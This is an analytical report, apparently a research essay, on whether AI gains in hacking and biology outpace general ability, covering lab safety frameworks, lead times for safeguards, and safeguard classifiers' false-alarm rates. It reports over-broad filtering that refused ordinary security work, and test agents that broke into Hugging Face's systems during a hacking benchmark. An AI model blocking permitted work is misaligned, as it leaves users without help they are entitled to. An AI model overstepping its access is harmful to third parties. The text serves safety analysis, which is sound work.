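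The Firefox results are hard to reconcile with a large reduction. The odds of a partial exploit almost tripled, a bigger gain than on ordinary software problems. Complete exploits remained too rare for the change to be meaningful. If Anthropic made 250 attempts per model, as it did in later tests, one model succeeded three times and the other twice.

Opus 4.7 might have improved even more without Anthropic's intervention, but Anthropic has not published a comparison with a version trained without it. Even if the intervention limited Opus 4.7, Opus 5 built complete Firefox exploits in more than half of its attempts about three months later, although Anthropic had not specifically trained it for cyber tasks.

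### Which abilities depend on particular data

A model's factual knowledge of dangerous biology depends heavily on particular training data. Removing less than a tenth of the documents reduced one model's score on the strictest test to chance, without noticeably reducing its other abilities. The main uncertainty is whether this would hold for today's best models, which are far larger than those in the public experiments and may be able to infer missing facts from ordinary science or look them up.

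Chemistry probably works the same way, but the evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues removed chemical-weapons text along with other material and reported one combined score, and the low scores of the two coding models show only a correlation. Practical laboratory skill doesn't depend much on either kind of text, because people have written down little of it.

Hacking ability appears to depend mainly on general programming skill. Beam and Opus 5 both became capable hackers with little of the most direct training, though nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes security text from training data, as has been done for biology. Exploit development may be a partial exception. If few documents contain the technical details it requires, filtering them out might slow exploit development while barely affecting vulnerability discovery.

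The large amount of public code helps explain why models are so much better at hacking than at laboratory work. But that code had been available for years, so it doesn't explain why their hacking ability jumped in April 2026. New data could have caused the jump only if developers changed what they trained on shortly before, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published enough to show whether they did.

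Developers can filter dangerous biology out of the training data and keep almost everything that customers want from a model. But to remove the basis of hacking, they would have to take out much of the code, and with it the programming ability they have worked hardest to build.

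## How evaluators' attention shapes the picture

Transfer, checkable rewards and training data could all make models better at hazardous tasks. Attention from evaluators could too, or it could merely make models look better at them.

Developers' safety policies specify which fields to watch. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a life-science model, has risk sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Developers have no comparable reason to watch law or logistics. AISI likewise tests areas "critical to national security and public safety", and its trends report presents "a selection of our findings". These priorities are sensible for a security body, but someone who reads only about those areas can't tell whether AI capabilities in other fields improved just as fast.

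### How selection can create a lead

Suppose a new model truly gains 10 points in each of ten fields, but each measured gain includes random error with a standard deviation of about 4 points. On average, the largest measured gain will be about 16 points and the second largest about 14. If a newspaper reports only those two, its readers will conclude that progress is concentrated in two fields, when it was equal in all ten.

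Luck alone would produce the largest gains in different fields each time, but the headlines are repeatedly about hacking and biology. Unequal testing can explain that. Suppose evaluators run eight tests of hacking, five of biology and one of law, all with the same true gain of 10 points and the same amount of luck. If they publicise the largest gain in each field, hacking will show about 15.7 points on average, biology 14.7 and law 10. If they publicise each field's average, all three will show about 10. Extra tests are misleading only when someone picks among the results. Otherwise they make the measurement more precise.

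### Counting the tests of one model

The counts of eight, five and one come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. They include variants, such as the four versions of SWE-bench, as separate tests, and exclude tests of the model's behaviour, safeguards and ability to do AI research.

| Field | Tests |
|---|---|
| Hacking, including three AISI networks | 8 |
| Hazardous biology | 5 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 0 |
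| Ordinary programming | 8 |
| Ordinary life science and chemistry | 6 |
| Mathematics | 3 |
| Health care | 2 |
| Law | 1 |
| Logistics | 0 |
| Other (office work, web research, documents, languages, puzzles) | 20 |

Ordinary tests outnumber hazardous ones by 40 to 13, so Anthropic hardly neglected them. But coverage is uneven across individual fields. Hacking got as many tests as all of ordinary programming, which is one of the main things Anthropic sells. For law, the card gives no earlier model's score for comparison, so it doesn't show how fast models are improving at legal work.

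Publicity is more skewed toward hazardous domains than testing is. The card's executive summary names all five of Anthropic's own hacking tests and none of the 40 ordinary ones. Biology takes up pages 7 to 22 of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Several of the biology tests were new to Turner, including one in which a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments.

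Chemistry is an exception, because Anthropic's card includes no hazard tests for it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with reports on 78 models, has a chemical benchmark, but it measures how well a model's safeguards resist misuse, not how much chemistry the model can do. A hazard can therefore get a lot of public attention while hardly anyone publishes measurements of the ability behind it.

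### How hard testers try

A score also depends on how much effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. They can let it use more tokens, give it better tools, allow more attempts, or test a version that doesn't refuse.

The effect can be large enough to change a trend. AISI's *More compute, more capability* re-estimated the institute's hacking time horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. The horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. That change would shorten the institute's earlier doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9. Hacking would then appear to be advancing faster than software, for which METR's doubling time is 4.2 months, but only because the budget had changed on one side of the comparison.

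Larger token budgets help more on some tasks than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five ordinary benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
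| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench: working with typed commands | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro: real software problems | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Testers already give models large token budgets for programming, so there is little to gain from raising them. In mathematics, the usual budget is too small to show a good deal of what models can do. On hacking contests, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Comparing hacking at that budget with mathematics at one million would therefore exaggerate hacking's lead. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, and those fields are also the easiest to train on.

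Budgets can even distort comparisons between attack and defence within security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that models solved more hacking contests as spending rose. On a test of investigating attacks, higher spending didn't reliably improve results, and Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than several rivals. An evaluator who raised the budget for both would see attack scores improve more than defence scores.

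Refusals are another source of unequal treatment. Anthropic's biology tests of Opus 5 included a version without safeguards, but its law test kept the safeguards on, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over whenever they were triggered. On FrontierBench, a set of science and engineering tasks, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 26% of attempts in this way. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, and presumably would have done better without the interruptions. Anthropic reports hacking scores for the same underlying model with safeguards off, under the name Mythos 5. Anyone who compared the two sets of results would underestimate the model's general ability and so overestimate its lead in hacking.

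Some differences in evaluators' attention favour less hazardous fields. Anthropic let Opus 5 use up to 10 million tokens on a web research test, and also tried teams of up to ten copies of the model. But it skipped expert testing and human trials in biology because it judged Opus 5 no more dangerous than Mythos 5.

Outsiders can rarely correct for such differences. EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, a database of published AI test results, covers more than 134,000 scores. About 78% of them lack at least one detail of the set-up, most often the limit on the length of the model's output.

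### Comparing fields with similar effort

McFadyen and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts, then estimated how strongly newer generations expanded the set of tasks models could do. The effect was largest for FrontierMath (0.63 on their scale), followed by hacking contests (0.49), Terminal-Bench (0.25), Humanity's Last Exam (0.19), HealthBench (0.10) and SWE-Bench Pro (0.04).

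AI hacking ability still improved faster than ordinary software ability when testers were generous with both, but not faster than mathematical ability. This fits an explanation based on checkable answers better than one based on danger. But the comparison has serious gaps. FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks. The hacking results came from earlier tests on a different set of models, which included Mythos Preview, while the other benchmarks included no models later than March 2026. None of the tests covered hazardous biology or chemistry.

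### Attention as a cause

Attention could also speed up progress itself. Once a company can measure a skill and sell it, it has a reason to improve it.

There is direct evidence that developers sell security skill and that at least one trains for it. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduces a model "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities", which the company offers to defenders. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1's abilities in Claude Security, a product for business customers, according to the model's system card. That establishes a commercial motive but doesn't show that Anthropic trained the model for security work. Neither product can explain the April 2026 jump, because the models behind them came later.

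The claim that hazard tests themselves become training targets is conjecture, since nobody appears to have published evidence that a developer trained a model on one. It is plausible because an automatic grader can be used for training as well as testing, and some developers help create the tests. Cheng and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to ExploitGym, and that Anthropic has published the data and software for another exploitation benchmark. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to prevent models from training on them.

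The timing also counts against this explanation for Mythos Preview, because ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic could have trained it on similar tests of its own, but that is also conjecture, and so is the outside researcher's argument that the company trained it on security tasks.

In this case, evaluators seem to have turned their attention to hacking after models became good at it. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploitation benchmark was hard enough for it. The new benchmarks that followed made further progress in hacking easier to see, while many ordinary benchmarks were close to saturation.

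### Evidence that selective testing can't produce

If attention alone created the appearance of a lead, biology should show one too. It is widely tested and publicised, yet models' biology scores have mostly kept pace with their general ability. Testers also publish results that show no large jump. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in biology.

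Some gains in hacking, such as Mythos Preview's on ExploitGym, are also far too large to be luck. Outside the benchmarks, Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Selective reporting of scores can't explain such discoveries. But the number of flaws found can still reflect how much companies spend looking for them, and this may be true of Epoch AI's disclosure figures.

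Confirmed software flaws show that AI's skill at finding them is real, but not that this skill grew faster than others. Showing that would require a similar record for harmless work, such as the number of contract errors that AI found and lawyers confirmed, and nobody seems to keep one. Computer-checkable proofs in mathematics are perhaps the best equivalent. Biology and chemistry have no public record comparable to the one for software flaws.

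### What a fair comparison would look like

A study could settle whether AI gains concentrate in hazardous fields by putting equal effort into evaluating many hazardous and harmless fields, all chosen before any results were seen. It might cover 20 fields, including hacking, hazardous biology and hazardous chemistry, with some of the others drawn at random from a list of occupations. Each hazardous field would also need a similar harmless one for comparison, such as software repair for hacking and ordinary laboratory planning for hazardous biology. If the work in both fields of a pair were equally easy to check, and both had similar amounts of published text, those factors would be less likely to explain any remaining gap.

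The tasks would have to be new and private, and take human experts similar lengths of time in every field. Evaluators would test several generations of models from more than one developer. They would remove refusals throughout and spend the same engineering time on tools. Equal token limits wouldn't be quite enough, since a limit may be ample for one kind of task and too small for another. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a wide range of matched token limits, which would show whether a model had stopped improving or had run out of tokens.

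The evaluators would also have to commit to their analysis in advance. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, propose a protocol for registering such plans before an evaluation. Here the plan would say how to compute each field's gain in log-odds beyond what general ability predicts, with that field's own tests removed from the general measure. It would also commit the evaluators to publishing every field. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

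1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The standard for declaring a lead would therefore have to be stricter, at about 0.25% per field.

That affects how many tasks the study needs. If scores are near 50% and each model tries each task once, the uncertainty in the difference between two fields' gains is roughly

standard error ≈ 4 ÷ √(tasks per field)

in log-odds. Suppose the odds of success grew 2.7 times as much in one field as in the other. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 125 tasks per field at the usual standard and about 240 at the stricter one. Few of today's hazard tests are that large. AISI's hacking suite in McFadyen and colleagues' study, for instance, had 71 tasks.

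The study could use up to 1.2 trillion tokens, with 240 tasks in each of 20 fields, five models and 50 million tokens per attempt. Access may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because few people outside the developers can test the best closed models without safeguards. SecureBio had 18 days between first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, and it was testing only one field.

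## When to strengthen safeguards

Developers have to choose safeguards without knowing how far hazardous abilities will get ahead of general ability. The leading companies' safety frameworks define which abilities require stronger safeguards, but give much less guidance on how early to start preparing them.

### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each hazardous domain. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, because the model could do serious harm before release.

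OpenAI's framework treats biology and chemistry as one category. OpenAI prioritizes biology tests and uses their results for both fields, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry alone might not trigger stronger safeguards.

When OpenAI wrote this version of the framework in April 2025, it hadn't determined which safeguards a Critical model would need. It committed to halting further development of any such model until it had determined them, and it expected to revise the framework before a model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, by which time it suspected that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

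Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, still has thresholds, including the two for chemical and biological weapons. But it relies more on a published roadmap of safety goals and on regular reports that assess the combined risk from all the company's models. This gives Anthropic more room for judgement and makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a particular safeguard is due.

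Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The 2025 versions pair them with early-warning tests, which are meant to flag when a model might reach a level before the next round of testing.

### The lead-time problem

Suppose a safeguard takes L months to prepare and the ability it guards against doubles every D months. Then

growth during preparation = 2^(L ÷ D)

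and work has to start when ability is at

starting point = threshold ÷ 2^(L ÷ D)

The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that AI hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months. If a safeguard takes six months to prepare, ability grows about 2.4 times in that period, so work must start when ability reaches about 41% of the threshold. With the institute's earlier estimate of 8 months, ability grows about 1.7 times and work can wait until 59%. The table also includes a doubling time of 2.9 months, which is roughly the figure when models get a much larger token budget.

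| Preparation time | Start at, if ability doubles every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 86% | 79% |
| 3 months | 77% | 64% | 49% |
| 6 months | 59% | 41% | 24% |
| 12 months | 35% | 17% | 6% |

If the threshold were a time horizon of eight hours, a developer that needed six months to put a safeguard in place would have to start when the time horizon reached about 3 hours 20 minutes, assuming the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months.

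A mistake about the doubling time can leave a safeguard unfinished when it is needed. A developer who trusted the 8-month figure would start work on the safeguard when models reached 59% of the threshold. If ability really doubled every 4.7 months, models would cross the threshold three and a half months later, two and a half months before the safeguard was ready.

The formula also assumes smooth growth. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, and a jump of that size would eliminate all six months of preparation time at once. To allow for both the preparation time and such a jump, preparation would have to start at about 15% of the threshold.

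Gaps between tests add to the delay, because a developer can't react to growth it hasn't measured. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). At a 4.7-month doubling time, ability grows 2.4 times between tests six months apart. A developer that also needs six months to prepare would have to start when ability is at 17% of the level that requires the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. The company later acknowledged that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't make such predictions with confidence.

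Strengthening safeguards can take months. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, with a deadline of January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, about seven and a half months after the start. Nobody has a reliable doubling time for dangerous capabilities in biology or chemistry, but if biological capability doubled every 4.7 months, it would have tripled while this work was under way.

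OpenAI's public warnings have come much later than the formula recommends. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) notes that OpenAI warned about biological weapons in June 2025 and released its first High model in that domain in July. OpenAI gave a similar warning about hacking that December, eight weeks before GPT-5.3-Codex. These gaps understate how long OpenAI prepared, since it had been working on its hacking safeguards for months before that launch.

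A developer can also gain time by holding a model back. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and released the model 27 days later. It could move that fast partly because it was improving existing safeguards.

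Strengthening safeguards can delay training and releases, and monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A pause of this kind works even if the forecast was wrong, but it doesn't protect the developer from what its competitors release.

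### Why a time horizon is only a stand-in for danger

No developer defines its hacking threshold in hours. The lead-time calculation uses time horizons because they are the best available measure that grows at a known rate, but a model whose time horizon is 41% of the threshold is not 41% as dangerous as a model at the threshold. It might be harmless in practice, or it might already be able to damage poorly defended targets.

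OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice. A model's horizon could double because it got better at discovering exploits, even if it still lacked the other two skills. The AI Security Institute likewise warns that its trend can't predict when AI will reach a particular threshold, or how well it would do against defended systems.

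The danger of a given horizon also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people can use it and how quickly defenders install fixes. No horizon is available for biology or chemistry, so the calculation can only show what a developer would have to do if growth there were as fast as in hacking.

### Choosing a trigger

A developer needs some signal for when to start strengthening safeguards. A general capability index is easy to update and usually available early. It gives good warning of a hazardous ability if that ability transfers mainly from ordinary training. The index would have worked for vulnerability discovery, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had nearly equal general scores and nearly equal results.

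It would have failed for exploit development, where Mythos 5 was far ahead. Direct training in one field hardly moves an index. If a developer averages 40 benchmarks, two of them on security, a gain confined to security raises the average by only a twentieth of that amount. The index could stay nearly flat while the model became much better at hacking.

OpenAI suggested a general trigger of this sort in November 2026. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at successive levels of ability, measured partly by perplexity:

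perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of the correct next token)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is the skill that pretraining teaches. Lower is better, and a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Reinforcement learning on security tasks might barely change perplexity, or even raise it, so perplexity would be a poor warning of capability gains from such training, the cause that is hardest to see from outside. OpenAI proposes to use it alongside other tests.

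Domain tests measure the ability directly, whatever caused it, but they can only be run once a model has been trained. They also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Testing can also be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking the hacking test ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Some safeguards therefore have to be ready before the tests that would show whether they are needed.

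Training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, gives the earliest signal because a developer knows it before training starts. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post about the original version of that policy, describes a rule requiring dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective compute (usually compute adjusted for better training methods) doubled. Compute was a useful signal when bigger training runs produced most of the progress. But by 2025, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before.

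Training compute also doesn't reflect what data a model was trained on. A compute trigger would have treated all of O'Brien and colleagues' models alike, although only those trained on unfiltered data had much knowledge of dangerous biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with European law, depends on legal compute thresholds, while its own Preparedness Framework does not.

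The best trigger therefore depends on the cause:

| Main cause of the ability | Most useful early signal | Signal most likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from general skill | General index | Training compute, if methods are improving fast |
| Direct training with verifiable rewards | A change in the training tasks | General index |
| Particular training data | A change in the data or its filtering | Training compute |
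| More effort by evaluators | Domain tests at constant effort | Domain tests with growing budgets |

Developers don't know which cause will dominate in their next model, but they know when they change its training. Adding a large set of security tasks or relaxing a biology filter should lead to new tests, even if the general index hasn't moved. OpenAI's framework requires testing for every frontier model it plans to release and for major changes in how people can use a model, but its list of examples doesn't include changes to training tasks or data.

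OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would identify direct training in hazardous skills in time to strengthen safeguards, provided the documentation covers what the tasks teach as well as how securely the run operates.

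### What tests can miss

Even a good domain test measures only the version of the model tested. The later version of Mythos Preview, for instance, was markedly better at hacking than the version the AI Security Institute tested first. The institute wrote that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may eventually get out of a model.

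In November 2026, Mowshowitz doubted that biology tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. A related problem is that Anthropic based its judgement of Mythos 5.2 partly on weaknesses it observed, and the next model may not have them. In hacking, for example, Opus 5 often finished the Firefox exploits that Opus 4.8 could usually only start.

Published biology results show no comparable jump, but it is unclear whether the tests could detect one. A test can reveal a jump only once the new model exists, which might be early enough to delay the model's release but is too late to start on a safeguard that takes six months.

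### Acting without proof

OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity is the clearest example of precaution. It was the first model OpenAI had treated this way at launch, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's warning tests, so the company reasoned that it could no longer rule out High ability.

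The model only matched its predecessor on the first test, a set of professional hacking contests. On the second, a set of web-application flaws, it succeeded 90% of the time, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On the third, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests lack active defenders and much of the clutter of a real network.

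The evidence was mixed. A model passed a network scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and a model with only a 10% chance per attempt would do that about 81% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and OpenAI measured consistency with the web-application test. The two models differed on that test by only about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts each), so luck may have played a part if that gap decided the High classification.

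OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This prevents a model that refuses from looking incapable, though it can make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach to AI research, which it also treats as a potential source of catastrophic risk. It judged Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold in this area, but found that such judgments were becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

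### The case against acting early

Activating safeguards early blocks legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt defensive security work and even tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Interrupting security work also creates risk, because a defender who can't use the model may leave a flaw unfixed.

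Some critics also think the danger is easier to correct than the frameworks imply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that misuse in biology and hacking is relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first, someone would notice, and the company could withdraw the model. The argument is more convincing for hacking, where small attacks are common, than for biology, where the first successful misuse could be a catastrophe. It doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

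Another objection is that thresholds lose their meaning. "Cannot rule out" is an easy standard to meet, and it gets easier as models approach the maximum scores on tests. By December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. If every model gets the label, customers and governments can't tell whether a model received it as a precaution or because tests found the capability. The same critique calls the High threshold for hacking vague, and points out that the definition uses the word "automate", although models might help human attackers enormously before they automate anything.

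The usual reply is that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If C is the cost of activating a safeguard unnecessarily and H is the harm from leaving it off when the model is dangerous, activation is worthwhile once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

C ÷ (C + H)

If the harm that stronger safeguards would prevent is 19 times the loss from strengthening them unnecessarily, a 5% chance that they are needed is enough to justify them. Nobody can estimate the harm from biological or chemical weapons well, but it could be enormous, which favours strengthening safeguards early. The balance is closer for hacking, because stronger safeguards also leave defenders with less protection.

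Much of the disagreement goes away if developers treat preparing a safeguard and switching it on as separate decisions. A company can build and test a filter without blocking anyone's work, so it can start at 41% of a threshold, or at 15%. It can wait to switch the filter on until tests can no longer rule the ability out. A developer can keep the label informative by saying whether it has concluded that the model has the ability or only failed to rule it out. OpenAI did this with Astra, announcing on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical ability and on 1 September that it had concluded the model had it.

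## How to set filters and access

After deciding to turn on a safeguard, a developer must choose which requests to block and whom to exempt. The usual tool is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block or reroute them.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

A classifier scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the developer sets a cut-off above which the system acts. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

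Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 95 correct flags and about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,050 is right. If the classifier flagged 0.1% of harmless requests instead, about one flag in 106 would be right. In general,

share of flags that are right = hc ÷ (hc + (1 − h)f)

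where h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. When harmful requests are this rare, a tenfold cut in false alarms makes a flag about ten times as reliable. Catching every harmful request instead of 95% of them would hardly change its reliability.

The first three rows below show how one classifier might behave at different cut-offs, and the last row shows a better classifier. The numbers are invented.

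| Classifier | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 99 | 500,000 (5%) | 1 in 5,050 |
| Middle cut-off | 95 | 100,000 (1%) | 1 in 1,050 |
| High cut-off | 80 | 10,000 (0.1%) | 1 in 126 |
| Better classifier | 95 | 10,000 (0.1%) | 1 in 106 |

Moving from the middle cut-off to the low one catches four more harmful requests and adds about 400,000 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is at least 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. It could be that bad to miss a request that would help someone make a biological weapon, but this is much harder to believe for a request for help breaking into one small company's website.

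The harm a false alarm does depends on how the developer handles flagged requests. At the middle cut-off, rerouting them to a weaker model gives about a thousand people a somewhat worse answer for each harmful request stopped. If the developer banned the senders instead, about a thousand innocent people would lose their accounts for each guilty one.

Repeated flags are better evidence, but they still aren't enough for an automatic ban, so a person should review the account before the company closes it. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 people who send 20 each, and the 100 harmful ones all come from five of them. If each harmless request has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about one innocent user in 1,000 will get three or more flags. A ban after three flags would remove all five attackers and about 500 innocent users. In practice the rule would be worse, because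 false alarms are not independent. Nearly everything a virologist asks is about viruses, so the rule would ban virologists first.

Anthropic reduces false alarms by screening Opus 5's traffic in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks everything and passes whatever it flags to a larger classifier. The two results together determine whether to block. For example, the probe might flag 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and the larger classifier might uphold 97% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Together they would catch 95% of harmful requests and flag 0.1% of harmless ones, and the larger classifier would read only about 200,000 of the 10 million requests.

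Training the model itself to refuse harmful requests adds another layer of protection. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 without the external filters, the model gave a harmless response to 96.3% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. If those rates held for the 10 million requests, about one refusal in 94 would be correct. Most real requests are about less sensitive subjects, so the true share of correct refusals could be higher.

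### What Fable 5 and Opus 5 block

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so when Anthropic released it to the public in June 2026, only the safeguards kept ordinary users from using Mythos 5's hacking ability. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories, which the table compares with the rules for Opus 5. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

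| Category | Examples | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Blocked | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing | Blocked | Blocked for users without an exemption |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Often blocked | Allowed in source code |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allowed, with false alarms | Allowed, with fewer false alarms |

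Anthropic also designed Fable 5's filter to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. It deliberately set the cut-off low, which it calls a wide "safety margin", and accepted that the filter would stop many requests that were probably harmless. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 with its filters on did about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests.

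Security professionals immediately noticed how much Fable 5's filter blocked. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", according to SC Media. Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, said that even asking for secure code set off the filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a harmless test in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

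Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June because of new US export controls and restored it on 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter on the restored model flagged harmless programming requests more often than before.

Opus 5, released later that month, has a narrower filter. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. The filter still blocks exploit development, penetration testing and the search for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that companies ship to customers.

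From its own testing, Anthropic forecast that this filter would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The system card reports a similar drop on FrontierBench, where filters flagged 42% of the calls to Fable 5 and 5% of the calls to Opus 5, a fall of 88%. But FrontierBench has only 74 tasks, which aren't typical of what customers ask. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never set off a filter on the same benchmark, which suggests that most of Fable 5's flags were false alarms, though OpenAI's filters may also be looser.

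If Fable 5's filter flagged 1% of harmless requests, an 85% cut would lower that rate to 0.15%. If the filter still caught the same share of harmful requests, about one flag in 160 would be correct, compared with one in 1,050 before the cut.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5's filter covers harmful requests nearly as well as Fable 5's. Three outside firms tried to get Opus 5 to complete a set of harmful example tasks. One succeeded on a single task after about 100 hours, and the other two succeeded on none. These tests covered tasks that Anthropic still wants to block, so they don't show what attackers might gain from the flaw-finding that Anthropic now allows.

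### Why the line falls between finding and exploiting

Anthropic says it based the split on what defenders need. Programmers have to check their own source code for flaws before they release it, whereas an attacker often has only the compiled program. Exploit development is less essential to defence.

The split also fits Opus 5's abilities, since the filter permits discovery, at which the model nearly matched Mythos 5, and blocks exploitation, at which it was far behind. An attacker who uses Opus 5 to find a flaw still has to do much of the harder work alone, though Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for the split.

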